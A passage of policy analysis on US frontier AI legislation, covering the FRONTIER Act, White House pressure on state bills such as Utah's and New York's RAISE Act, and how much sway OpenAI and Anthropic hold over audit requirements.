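Votes matter much more in Congress. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, who wanted preemption, and Trahan, who wanted oversight, each accepted the other's goal. Sixteen days after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed keeping the oversight and giving up much of the preemption. Changes in bargaining power explain that proposal better than lobbying does, since CCIA had been campaigning for the opposite. But Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, as well as President Trump's signature, so the final terms could move back toward broader preemption.

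Federal pressure has had mixed results. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", and the bill died, even though it didn't require an audit. But Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Trump's December order against state AI laws, and Illinois went further the following year. The White House may have more influence over Republican legislators than Democratic ones, which would help explain why all three frontier laws come from states that Democrats control. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, according to Keith.

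Trade associations have lost too often for the industry as a whole to control AI legislation. They failed to stop Illinois's audit requirement, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a much better record at shaping these laws. California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic supported only cautiously, was vetoed. SB 53 passed with Anthropic's support after legislators removed its audit requirement, and both companies welcomed New York's law, which had no such requirement. An audit requirement became law only when both companies endorsed it. MultiState says that OpenAI's change of position helped the Illinois bill.

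Legislators may therefore be waiting for the leading developers' consent before they add a new duty, which would give those developers significant influence even when the rules become stricter. But four bills are too few to establish a pattern, and the alarm over Mythos could have influenced both the companies and the legislators at the same time. A state frontier law enacted over the opposition of both OpenAI and Anthropic would show that their consent isn't necessary, but no state has enacted one yet.
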